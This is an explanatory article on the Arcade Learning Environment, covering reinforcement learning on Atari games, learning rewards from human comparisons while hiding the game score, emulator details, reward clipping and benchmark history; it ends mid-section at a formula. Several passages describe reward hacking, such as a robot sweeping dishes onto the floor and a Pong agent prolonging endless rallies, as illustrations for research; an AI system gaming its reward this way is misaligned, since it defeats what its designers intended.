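# The Arcade Learning Environment and the Use of Known Rewards to Test Learned Objectives

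## Rewards, learned objectives and the Atari 2600

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is free, open-source software that runs games for the Atari 2600, a home video game console from 1977, as test problems for learning programs. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013) presented it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as a way to measure general competence, meaning whether a single program can learn to play dozens of different games without being tailored to them. The games award points, and the ALE passes changes in the score to the program as its reward. Researchers have since also used the ALE to test learned objectives by hiding the score, having a program learn from feedback what it is supposed to achieve, and then using the score to measure how far the result falls short.

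### Reinforcement learning, with Pong as the example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can from its environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and, in the ordinary set-up, receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. In the Atari experiments on learned objectives, the policy is usually a deep neural network, and learning means adjusting the network so that the agent collects more reward.

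Pong, the table tennis game that Atari released in 1972, is an example. The agent moves one paddle up and down, and a built-in opponent moves the other. The observation is the last few screen images, since a single image does not show which way the ball is travelling. The reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent, and 0 at every other step, which is nearly all of them. The first player to reach 21 points wins, according to 8bitmp3's *Tutorial Policy Gradients Deep RL with Pong from Scratch*. Each game is an episode, a stretch of play that ends with the environment resetting. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so a 21–15 win has a return of +6, and the worst possible defeat has a return of −21.

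A reward indicates how well an agent did but not what it should have done instead, so the agent has to try different actions to learn (researchers call this exploration). The reward also comes late. In Pong, the agent receives +1 only when the ball leaves the screen, well after the stroke that won the point, and nothing it does in between affects the point.

Because rewards arrive at different times, training algorithms usually work with a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

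$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. An Atari agent usually makes one decision every four frames, and the console draws 60 frames a second, so 15 steps take one second of Pong. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so the agent would have no reason to move toward a ball still half a screen away. Researchers normally report an agent's performance as the undiscounted sum of its rewards.

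### Objectives that nobody can write down

An experimenter using Pong already has a reward, because the game's programmers wrote a scoring rule. Many of the tasks people might want a machine to do have no such rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor data, such as camera pixels and joint angles, and it is not clear which function would increase exactly when the egg is being scrambled properly.

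A designer can always write a simpler reward that roughly matches the goal, but the agent then optimizes that reward instead of the goal. If a robot clearing a table is rewarded for how little is left on it, the robot can get the maximum reward by sweeping the dishes onto the floor. This is reward hacking, behavior that raises the agent's reward but fails to do what its designers intended.

One way around the difficulty is for a person to demonstrate the task. The agent can copy the person's actions directly (imitation learning), or an algorithm can infer a reward function that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning). Both methods require someone who can perform the task, and Christiano and colleagues note that people would find it hard to control a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape.

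Imitation also keeps the agent at roughly the demonstrator's level. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used recordings of an expert game tester playing nine Atari games. In one of them, Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and strong players tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The tester does not do this in the recordings. When the experimenters added labels that automatically ranked the tester's play above the agent's early attempts, the agent did worse at Breakout.

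Comparisons require less from annotators, who only need to recognize good behavior. An annotator watches two clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better or both as equally good. Christiano and colleagues also found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could grade them consistently. However, each comparison provides little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that each annotator provides a few hundred bits per hour.

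An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of play, too many for a person to reward it throughout. Both teams therefore used the comparisons to train a second neural network, called a reward model. It predicts a reward for any moment of play, and the agent trains on these predictions. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

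There are now two reward functions to keep apart. The learned reward, $\hat r$, is the output of the reward model. The true reward, $r$, is the function that the experimenter treats as correct. Christiano and colleagues connect people's judgments to a reward function with a definition: $r$ generates a person's preferences if the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 whenever

$$\sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t),$$

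where $o$ and $a$ are the observations and actions in each clip. In Pong, a clip in which the agent wins a point totals +1, an uneventful rally totals 0 and a lost point totals −1. A person whose preferences follow the score would rank the clips in that order.

Comparisons between clips rank them but don't determine the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward leaves the answers unchanged, as does adding the same constant at every step if the clips are equally long. There is therefore no reason to expect the learned rewards to equal the true ones. Ibarz and colleagues count a learned reward as perfectly aligned if it matches the true reward up to a change of scale and an added constant.

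### Hiding a reward that is already known

Nobody has the correct reward $r$ for the egg-scrambling robot. The agent can still learn to increase the reward model's output, but a high learned reward shows only that the agent is good at doing this. The designers can judge the robot's behavior by watching it, but they cannot measure the error in the learned reward without $r$ to compare it with.

Christiano and colleagues worked both with and without a known reward in a single game, Enduro, in which the player drives a racing car and has to pass other cars. In one experiment, contractors compared clips after reading a short description of the task, and the authors plotted the agent's score next to that of an agent trained on the real reward. The agent with human feedback scored higher, apparently because people gave credit for any progress toward passing a car. In another experiment, the authors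 themselves used about 1,300 comparisons to teach the agent to keep level with the other cars, which the game does not score. They report that the car stays almost exactly even with the others for "a substantial fraction of the episode", though changes in the background confuse it, and they published videos. That is decent evidence that the method can teach something new, but it does not show how far the learned reward is from the intended one, or whether a rival method would have come closer. As the authors acknowledge, tasks without a score are the ones where their approach would be of practical use.

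Researchers can test a method for learning objectives on a task with a known reward. They hide the reward from the agent, have the agent learn an objective from feedback, and then compare the result with the hidden reward. They can compare the agent's game score with that of an agent trained on the true reward, which Christiano and colleagues aimed to nearly match. They can also run the learned reward model over recorded play and check whether its totals rise and fall with the true ones.

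This design catches errors like one that occurred in Pong. In one variant of their experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout it. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. In a simplified version of this failure, a reward model that had learned only half of the scoring rule would give −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else. An endless rally would then earn 0, the maximum, and so would a 21–0 win, even though their true rewards differ by 21 points. Someone who watched a few seconds of the rally might well mistake it for competent play.

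A gap between the agent's score and the target can have several causes. When the labels follow the score exactly, Ibarz and colleagues name two possible causes: the reward model fits the labels badly, or the agent fails to maximize a good learned reward. Human annotators add two more, since they may mislabel clips or want something other than the score. Wanting something else is not really a mistake, because the score is the "true" reward only in the sense that the experimenter chose it as the standard for evaluation. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game full of deadly traps, the annotator penalized dying, whereas the game score does not.

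Ibarz and colleagues give two reasons for using games with a built-in score. Such games allow them to "objectively evaluate the performance of our method", and they permit "more rapid experimentation with 'synthetic' (simulated) human preferences". A program with access to the score can stand in for the annotator by preferring whichever clip earned more points, which saves a good deal of labor. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds for an average comparison, and an experiment with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues report a single run with human feedback and an average of three runs with simulated feedback.

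This design can test methods only on objectives that someone has already written down, in this case briefly enough to fit on a 1970s game cartridge. A method that recovers a scoring rule like Pong's may not recover what people mean by a clean table, and no experiment with a hidden game score can check whether it does.

### The console

The Atari 2600 went on sale in 1977 and stayed on the market for over a decade. According to Bellemare and colleagues, it has a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory, and a typical cartridge holds two to four kilobytes of game code. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with a palette of 128 colors. The player uses a joystick with nine positions and one button, which gives 18 possible actions. Developers released over 500 original games for the machine, including shooters, puzzles, sports games, action-adventures and home versions of arcade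 games such as Pac-Man and Space Invaders. Bellemare and colleagues saw the limited hardware as an advantage because it keeps the games simple enough for near-term progress, though they still challenge human players. The small memory also helps with hidden rewards, because a running game normally has to keep its score somewhere in those 128 bytes, where other software can read it exactly.

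## How the emulator turns a game into a reinforcement learning problem

The ALE runs on top of Stella, an open-source emulator that imitates the Atari 2600's hardware closely enough to run the original game code. Stella provides a playable game, but a reinforcement learning problem also needs a reward at every step and a definite end to each episode. Bellemare and colleagues added both in what they call a game-handling layer. For each supported game, this layer contains a short piece of code that finds the score in the console's memory and checks whether the game is over.

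### One step, from joystick to reward

In Frostbite, the player jumps between drifting ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo. Suppose the agent chooses to jump to the next row of ice. The ALE sends the action to Stella as a joystick movement, and Stella runs the game code for one frame. The game moves the floes, calculates where the player has landed and adds any points to the score. The ALE's code for Frostbite then reads the new score, subtracts the previous one and checks whether the game has ended. The agent receives the new screen as its observation and the difference in score as its reward, along with a signal if the episode has ended.

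By default the observation is the whole screen. Researchers can request a grayscale version or the 128 bytes of memory instead, according to *Environments*, a documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the ALE. They can also choose between all 18 actions and a smaller set that leaves out those with no effect in the game. The console runs at 60 frames per second, but Bellemare and colleagues report that Stella can run at up to 6,000, so an hour of play takes as little as 36 seconds.

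A programmer who adds a game must write its reward and termination rules, which takes some judgment. Pong shows a score for each player, and the ALE bases the reward on the difference between them. Some games can continue forever, as Tennis does if the agent never serves, so Bellemare and colleagues let experimenters end an episode after a fixed number of frames. Their own limit was 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play, and the current default is 108,000, or half an hour. A few games don't start until the player acts. In Breakout, the screen doesn't change until the player presses the fire button, so an agent that never presses it earns no reward.

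When an episode ends, the ALE stops the emulation until it receives a reset command, which is separate from the reset switch on the original console. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* explain that this separation prevents a player from restarting the game through button presses, and also handles games that restart themselves after a while.

### Saving and restoring a game

The ALE can save the emulator's complete state, including the memory, the processor's registers and its address counters, and restore it later. A program can therefore try an action, check the result and go back. Bellemare and colleagues used this to test planning, in which an agent searches through possible futures before each move instead of learning from past play.

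Search is hard even with a perfect simulator, because 18 actions at each of 60 frames give one second of play 18⁶⁰ possible action sequences, or about 10⁷⁵. With a budget of 100,000 simulated steps per frame, a search that tried every branch equally could look ahead only about a third of a second. A method called UCT uses more of its simulated steps on promising branches. In Seaquest, where the player rescues swimmers with a submarine, UCT scored 5,132 points, compared with 288 for the equal search and 665 for the best learning agent. However, the planners had a large advantage over the learners, since they could simulate moves in the actual game before choosing one and took around 15 seconds per action.

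An experimenter can also use exact restoration to start two agents from the same position. Since version 0.7.0, released in 2021, users can choose whether a saved state includes the random number generator, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026). If it does, any randomness that the ALE itself adds to the game also repeats.

### The reward as a difference in score

Let $S_t$ be the game score after step $t$, with $S_0 = 0$ at the start of an episode. The reward is

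$$r_t = S_t - S_{t-1}.$$

If the episode lasts $T$ steps, the sum of its rewards is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = (S_1 - S_0) + (S_2 - S_1) + \cdots + (S_T - S_{T-1}) = S_T.$$

The undiscounted return adds and subtracts each intermediate score once, so it equals the score a human player would see at the end of the game.

On the first level of Frostbite, landing on a white floe earns 10 points and catching a fish earns 200, according to *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). The table follows six steps of an invented game of Frostbite. Its last row applies a common adjustment called clipping, which replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1.

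| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | white floe | none | white floe | fish | none | white floe | |
| Score | 10 | 10 | 20 | 220 | 220 | 230 | |
| Reward | 10 | 0 | 10 | 200 | 0 | 10 | 230 |
| Clipped reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The six rewards add up to the final score of 230, but with a discount factor of 0.99, their discounted sum from the first step is about 223. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that agents generally score better when they maximize the discounted sum, even though researchers judge them on the undiscounted one.

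### What happens to the screen before the agent sees it

Most researchers process the ALE's output before passing it to an agent. Much of the usual procedure comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). That paper introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in screen images and estimates how much future reward each available action will bring.

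The agent usually chooses an action every four frames, and the ALE repeats that action in between, which is called frame skipping. Running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so the agent can play almost four times as many games in the same time. The reward for each decision is the total over the skipped frames, as *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024) describes. Bellemare and colleagues had used five frames per action, which gives 12 decisions per second of play instead of 15.

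Many Atari games draw some objects only on every other frame because of the console's limited hardware, so an agent that looks at every fourth frame could miss them altogether. Machado and colleagues explain that players in the 1970s did not notice the flicker because the phosphors in their televisions faded slowly enough to keep the objects visible between frames. Mnih and colleagues found that the lasers in Space Invaders became invisible, so they used a skip of three for that game. The usual remedy now is max-pooling, which takes the brighter value at each pixel from the last two frames of each group of four. An object drawn in either frame then normally appears in the result.

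A full-color screen contains 100,800 numbers, three for each of its 33,600 pixels. Converting it to grayscale and resizing it to 84 by 84 pixels reduces that to 7,056. The square shape dates from 2013, when Mnih and colleagues cropped the image to suit software that accepted only square inputs.

The last four processed images then go into the network together, a step called frame stacking. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that four images taken four frames apart cover 16 frames of history, a little over a quarter of a second. If we number those frames 1 to 16, the network receives the combined images of frames 3 and 4, 7 and 8, 11 and 12, and 15 and 16, but nothing from the other eight frames.

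Many set-ups also vary the starting position by making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of an episode. An Atari 2600 has no source of randomness, so without some variation an agent could get a high score by memorizing a sequence of button presses. Current versions of the ALE can also vary play during an episode through sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action in place of its new one.

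### What clipping hides

Some games award points one at a time and others in the thousands, so a learning rate that works for one may fail in another. Mnih and colleagues wanted to use the same settings in all seven of their games, so during training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. They acknowledged that this could hurt performance because the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude". They evaluated the trained agents on the unmodified games.

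Clipping can reverse the order of two plans. In Frostbite, landing on four white floes earns 40 points, while catching one fish and landing on two floes earns 220. After clipping, each reward counts as 1, so the floes alone are worth 4 and the plan with the fish is worth 3. An agent that maximizes the clipped reward will choose the floes and give up 180 points. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already −1, 0 or 1, or in Freeway, which awards one point each time a chicken crosses the road.

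Other methods also bring rewards onto a similar scale. Machado and colleagues describe agents that divide every reward by the size of the first nonzero reward they receive. In the Frostbite example, that first reward would be 10, so a floe would count for 1 and a fish for 20, which keeps their ratio. The method fails if the first reward is unusual. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, normalize rewards using statistics updated during play.

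Clipping is still common, though, so many Atari agents do not optimize the game score that researchers use to evaluate them. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains agents on clipped rewards and reports their unclipped game scores. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) leaves the rewards unclipped during play but stores only their signs for training, which is equivalent to clipping when scores are whole numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes clipping as often acceptable for learning robust behavior but distinguishes it from optimizing the original score.

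Clipping complicates the central comparison in experiments with hidden scores, because the agent described as trained on the true reward may have trained on a clipped version of it. A reward model that has learned to assign more reward to a fish than to a floe would then contain information missing from the clipped reward. An agent trained on the learned reward could in principle score higher for that reason alone.

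### How loosely the games fit the mathematics

Researchers usually define reinforcement learning algorithms for a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $X$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states, a reward function $R(x, a)$ and a transition function $P(x' \mid x, a)$, which gives the probability of moving to state $x'$ after taking action $a$ in state $x$. The Markov property means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so an agent that knows the current state does not need to remember earlier ones.

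In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) argues that the ALE fits this definition less well than that of a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations that reveal only part of the state. The simplest reading treats the screen as the state, the joystick positions as the actions, and Stella as the transition function, but a single screen in Pong does not show the direction of the ball. Skipping and stacking frames are ways of coping with the missing information.

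As evidence, he trained DQN on five games, with five runs per setting, and varied the number of frames skipped and stacked. Both changes greatly affected performance. The stacking result supports his argument better, because earlier screens should add little if one screen already contained the whole state. Frame skipping also changes how often the agent can act, which could alter its score even in a perfect MDP.

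The ALE has something very close to a complete state, but agents rarely see it. Machado and colleagues note that the contents of memory and the joystick inputs are enough to infer the emulator's next state. This information does not necessarily make learning easier. When Bellemare and colleagues gave a simple learning agent all 1,024 bits of memory, it did no better overall than agents that worked from the screen.

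The set of actions is also less fixed than the definition suggests. Most libraries offer the agent only the actions that have distinct effects in a game, so Phoenix, a space shooter, has 8 actions instead of 18. People originally played Pong and Breakout with a paddle controller, a knob that turns continuously, and the ALE reduces its motion to a few discrete movements. Castro found that switching between the full and reduced sets could change DQN's results considerably. He adds that clipping makes the reward partially observable too, because very different game states can produce the same clipped reward.

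Many games give the player several lives, and an experimenter can end a training episode when the agent loses one or when the game is over. Ending it early may teach the agent to avoid dying, since no further reward follows. Machado and colleagues recommend waiting until the game is over, partly because the life counter is game-specific information and partly because earlier work had found that using it can hurt performance. Castro's experiments with DQN show that the choice can matter a great deal. When the score is hidden, ending an episode at every death also gives the agent information about dying that did not come from the annotator.

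Researchers can make this choice without noticing. Of the four popular code libraries whose default settings Castro lists, Gymnasium and Dopamine continue the episode after a lost life, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it. Researchers who train the same algorithm on the same game can therefore be giving it different problems, depending on the library they use.

Version changes and overlapping settings cause similar problems. The ALE's current "v5" games use a frame skip of four and sticky actions, while the older "NoFrameskip-v4" games, still available, use neither. Before version 0.7.4, released in February 2022, the v5 games defaulted to a skip of five and all 18 actions. The experiments in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* combined the built-in skip of four with additional software that also skipped four, so each action lasted 16 frames and the agent made fewer than four decisions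 per second. The paper discloses this setting and uses it in all its Atari runs, so comparisons among its own agents are unaffected, but comparing their scores with those from a standard set-up would be misleading.

Castro recommends that researchers state exactly how their software corresponds to the formal problem, including the discount factors they use for training and evaluation. His experiments show that "trained on the ALE" is an incomplete description of an experiment. They cover one algorithm and a limited set of games, so they do not show how much each setting would matter for other agents.

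### Rewriting the games for faster hardware

Stella runs on a computer's ordinary processor (CPU), while neural networks usually train on graphics processors (GPUs), and moving data between them takes time. To avoid this delay, Delfosse and colleagues built JAXtari by rewriting 45 Atari games in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs for GPUs. They programmed each game's movement, collisions, scoring and end-of-game rules by hand instead of running the original cartridge code, so that thousands of copies can run at once on the same chip as the agent.

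The rewritten games can return an image or a list of the visible objects and their properties, such as position and speed. JAXtari also saves work by drawing only the frames the agent needs, directly at the reduced size, while Stella has to draw every frame.

A rewritten game is useful as a substitute only if it behaves like the original, so Delfosse and colleagues checked this in four stages. First, a language model compiled a specification of each game from the ALE documentation and the original manuals. A second model compared the specification with the new code to find missing rules and code that matched no rule. Human experts then reviewed the findings and played the two versions side by side. Finally, the team trained agents on both versions with the same settings and compared their progress.

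Frostbite shows why the human stage was useful. The player can press the fire button to reverse a row of ice, which normally removes one block from the igloo. The second model found code that stops reversals from removing blocks once the igloo is complete, a rule missing from the specification. The experts tested this in the original game and confirmed it.

For the final stage, the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, on 15 games with three runs each. Agents that learned from images improved along similar curves in both versions and ended with returns "in the same order of magnitude". This is good evidence that the rewritten games pose similar learning problems, but two scores could differ by a factor of five and still meet that description. Delfosse and colleagues say that JAXtari is not a drop-in substitute for the emulator. Small differences in timing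 and collisions may remain, and an agent trained on one version cannot be expected to play the other. JAXtari also lacks the original games' difficulty and mode switches.

JAXtari ran at least 1 million steps per second on a single Nvidia A100 GPU in each of the 15 games. The ALE's own version for running many games in parallel reached at most 360,000 on two server CPUs with a total of 128 cores, and EnvPool, another fast Atari program, reached 280,000. For agents that learn from images, the average speedup was about fivefold. These figures compare different hardware as well as different software. The ALE's May 2026 release extended GPU support to its parallel version, which Delfosse and colleagues ran on CPUs.

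Training time is perhaps the more useful measure. PPO agents completed 100 million steps from images in 32 minutes on average, with 2,048 games running in parallel. Each step covers four frames, so this amounts to 400 million frames, or about 77 days of continuous play. At the 6,000 frames per second that Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2013, the emulation alone would have taken more than 18 hours. Agents that received lists of objects instead of images needed eight minutes on average.

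Because the rules are now ordinary Python code, researchers can also change what a game rewards. In Kangaroo, for example, they can penalize the player for punching monkeys, which gives them a known reward that differs from the original score. Delfosse and colleagues caution that a modification can change a game's objective, difficulty or best strategy, which may make comparisons with the unmodified game ambiguous.

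## Why Atari games became the standard test, and where the benchmark stands

Before 2013, researchers who tested learning programs on Atari games generally used only one or two games, and often not the original versions. Bellemare and colleagues mention studies of restricted forms of Pitfall! and Frogger, and a study of Pong and Frogger that used the researchers' own simulator. Bellemare and colleagues considered a handful of test problems poor evidence of general competence because a researcher can keep adjusting a method until it suits those few problems (method overfitting). The final score also leaves out the expert work needed to get the method running on a different problem.

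### The case for games written by outsiders

Bellemare and colleagues set three conditions for a better test. The problems should vary enough to support a claim of generality. Each should be interesting enough to represent situations an agent might face in practice. And an independent party should have created the problems, so that they do not reflect the experimenter's biases.

Atari games meet the variety condition fairly easily, since a shooter, a boxing match and a maze game call for different skills. They also meet the independence condition, because their developers wrote them to sell and had no learning algorithm to promote. It is harder to show that the games represent situations an agent would face in practice. The 2013 paper argues that games made for people contain the same kind of unexpected complexity that people deal with elsewhere.

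Pong illustrates how a commercial game differs from one built for research. Researchers had already built several versions of Pong for their experiments, in which the objects follow simple mechanics, a game lasts 200 to 1,000 steps, and the agent often receives just five or six numbers describing the situation. A game of Pong on the Atari can easily last 10,000 steps. The paddle moves only on every other frame, and its response to the controls is so complicated that predicting its position requires knowing the last 18 actions. Researchers designing a problem themselves would probably not include these quirks. The quirks make the game a harder test, although a robot would have different ones.

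The games' independence from researchers is also valuable when the score is hidden. A researcher who invents a task for testing reward learning might unintentionally choose a reward that is easy for the method to learn. Pong's programmers wrote its scoring rule without knowing about reward models, so they could not have tailored it to them.

Researchers had been comparing general methods in competitions for years. The International Planning Competition, which began in 1998, set problems such as coordinating a group of robots to paint a tiled floor. The Reinforcement Learning Competition ran from 2004 to 2009 and included Tetris and a version of Super Mario. Bellemare and colleagues objected that researchers supplied the vast majority of the tasks themselves, so a typical task reflected what they were already working on. Researchers kept returning to two standard exercises, Mountain Car (driving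 an underpowered car out of a valley) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed pendulum).

This objection applies less to Super Mario, which also began as a commercial game. The bigger difference from the ALE was that the organizers gave the agent a list of the objects in the game, while an agent in the ALE has to identify them from the screen. Another contest, the General Game Playing competition, gave each program a logical description of the rules, which the ALE does not provide.

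### How the 2013 study chose its games

Outsiders wrote the games, but researchers choose which ones to use, and that choice can reintroduce the bias. Bellemare and colleagues addressed this by tuning their methods on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and testing them on others.

"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" took its test set from the 381 Atari 2600 games that Wikipedia listed in July 2012. A game qualified if it had its own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, ran in the ALE, and was neither adult-themed nor a prototype. The test set is a random sample of 50 of the 123 games that qualified. Requiring a Wikipedia page favors well-known titles, so the sample represents popular Atari games better than it represents the whole catalog. According to the paper, a researcher would ideally run a method on the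 test games only once and make no changes afterward.

The agents learned with SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that predates deep learning. Here it estimated future reward as a weighted sum of simple features. In the simplest version, each feature recorded whether a certain color appeared in a certain part of the screen. With 128 colors and a grid of 16 by 14 tiles, this gave 28,672 features. The researchers tried five feature sets, trained agents with each for 5,000 episodes per game, and repeated the whole procedure 30 times.

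Three programs that learned nothing served as baselines for the learners. One pressed buttons at random, another repeated a single action throughout the game, and the third repeated one action 95% of the time and otherwise chose at random. At least one learner beat all three baselines in 40 of the 55 games, but none did in the other 15, even though this was a low standard. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the best policy was to avoid losing points by refusing to play.

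The separate test set was useful for judging DISCO, a method that tried to detect the objects on the screen. DISCO did reasonably well on the five games used for tuning, with 755 points in Asterix compared with 987 for the best learner. In Zaxxon, one of the unseen games, it scored 70, while the best learner scored 3,365. DISCO would have looked like a respectable method if only the results from the tuning games had been reported.

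### From seven games to all 57

The learners of 2013 depended on features that people had designed. Later the same year, Mnih and colleagues replaced these with DQN, whose network learned its own features from the screen. It estimates a quantity $Q^*(s, a)$, the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

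$$Q^*(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $a'$ is any action the agent could take there. The equation can be used to train the network without a teacher. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, the network's highest estimate for the next situation is 5, and the discount factor is 0.99. The target for that action is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network had predicted 5.2, training raises the prediction slightly.

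To explore, DQN begins with entirely random actions and reduces their share to 10% over the first million frames. Consecutive moments of a game look very similar, which makes them poor training data, so DQN stores up to a million frames of recent experience and trains on small batches drawn from them at random. This is called experience replay. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about the later version of DQN, performance deteriorated severely when the researchers turned it off.

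Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on seven games for 10 million frames each, or about 46 hours of play. It outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. DQN used the same network design and training settings for every game, which was possible because the ALE presents every game through the same kind of screen, controls and reward. Mnih and colleagues chose their games less carefully than Bellemare and colleagues had. The seven were popular titles, and three of them (Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders) came from the set that the earlier study had reserved for tuning.

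Even so, the result surprised people who worked on game-playing programs. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) recalls that researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games, and that the master's theses of "stubborn students" had confirmed this. He credits faster graphics processors for the change. Within a few years, AlphaGo, which combined deep reinforcement learning with search, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one.

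In February 2015, a larger team at Google DeepMind published results for 49 games in the journal *Nature*. DQN beat earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them, according to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, a summary of the paper. On 29 games it reached at least 75% of the level of a professional games tester, on a scale where random play counts as 0%. It fell short of that mark on the other 20 and scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Earlier tests on seven games had shown that the method could work, but testing on 49 also revealed a kind of game in which it failed completely.

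The ALE was free and had a simple interface, so other programmers could build on it. Code libraries such as Dopamine, Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and Gymnasium now give researchers ready-made versions of the games, and some also include the standard algorithms. A newcomer can reproduce a published baseline without writing an agent from scratch, though differences in the libraries' default settings can distort comparisons with the published results.

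Researchers gradually settled on a set of 57 games. In 2020, Badia and colleagues at DeepMind presented Agent57, the first agent to score above the human baseline on every one of them. Human scores were a natural target because the games were made for people. Requiring an agent to beat the baseline on every game exposed failures that an average could hide, such as those on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that an agent may play for a long time without finding one. Standard algorithms still do badly on some of the games, and Delfosse and colleagues list Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing among those that remain hard for PPO.

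Agents reached these scores with far more practice than a person would need. The usual training run since DQN has been 200 million frames, or more than 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. (Castro's paper gives 38 hours, evidently a slip for days.) As Castro recounts, Kaiser and colleagues proposed a much shorter test in 2020, the 100k benchmark. It allows 100,000 agent steps, or 400,000 frames, which is just under two hours of play. The benchmark measures sample efficiency, or how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience. An emulator suits this test because it counts frames exactly, so the budget is the same amount of play on any computer.

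Kaiser and colleagues reported that on the new benchmark their method, SimPLe, outperformed Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN. Van Hasselt and colleagues disputed the comparison, showing that Rainbow was significantly stronger when properly tuned for the short runs. By 2023, Schwarzer and colleagues had an agent that exceeded human performance within the two-hour limit. They also trained it for longer to make sure they had not fitted it too closely to that limit.

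### Whether Atari is used up

As agents improved, further gains became harder, and Castro describes a general sense that the ALE is now saturated and uninteresting. Researchers have an incentive to move to newer benchmarks, where improvements are easier to show. Castro accepts that this is hard to argue with if the ALE serves only to rank agents by score, but he points out that few researchers care about Atari for its own sake. They hope to develop methods that work on real problems, and successful applications of reinforcement learning have so far mostly needed a team of experts.

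He argues that a method will transfer more easily if researchers understand why it works, and that high scores do not provide that understanding. He cites work in which he and a colleague improved DQN significantly just by replacing the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. In a new comparison of DQN and Rainbow, he averaged the results over several subsets of the games, with five runs per game, and found that their ranking could change dramatically depending on the subset. A researcher who reports only a few games may therefore be measuring the choice of games as much as the algorithm.

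These findings are good evidence that researchers can still learn from experiments on Atari. They are weaker evidence that the lessons will carry over to other problems, which is Castro's ultimate goal, because all the experiments use Atari games. The platform keeps gaining new uses. In 2024, Farebrother and Castro extended it so that an agent can choose from a continuous range of inputs as well as the usual 18 actions, but the extension does not yet cover the paddle controllers of Pong and Breakout.

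Saturation is useful in experiments that hide the game score from the agent. If agents trained on the true reward already play a game well, a poor result from an agent trained on a learned reward is more likely to reflect a fault in that reward. DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge even with full access to the score, so an experimenter could learn very little from a reward-learning method that also scored zero.

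Delfosse and colleagues, by contrast, call the benchmark "far from being solved". They do not dispute the superhuman scores, but argue that agents often earn them by relying on details of a particular game, such as the color or exact position of an object, and that these shortcuts fail when the details change. An earlier study by several of the same researchers found that agents can do worse even when a game is changed in ways that make it easier for people.

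To test this more widely, the team trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games in JAXtari and then ran them, without further training, on modified versions. In Breakout, a modification might enlarge the paddle, change the color of the ball or make it drift to the right. In Freeway, it might replace the chicken with a frog. The researchers measured the effect with a quantity called performance change:

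$$\text{PC} = \frac{A_{\text{modified}} - A_{\text{original}}}{|A_{\text{original}}|}$$

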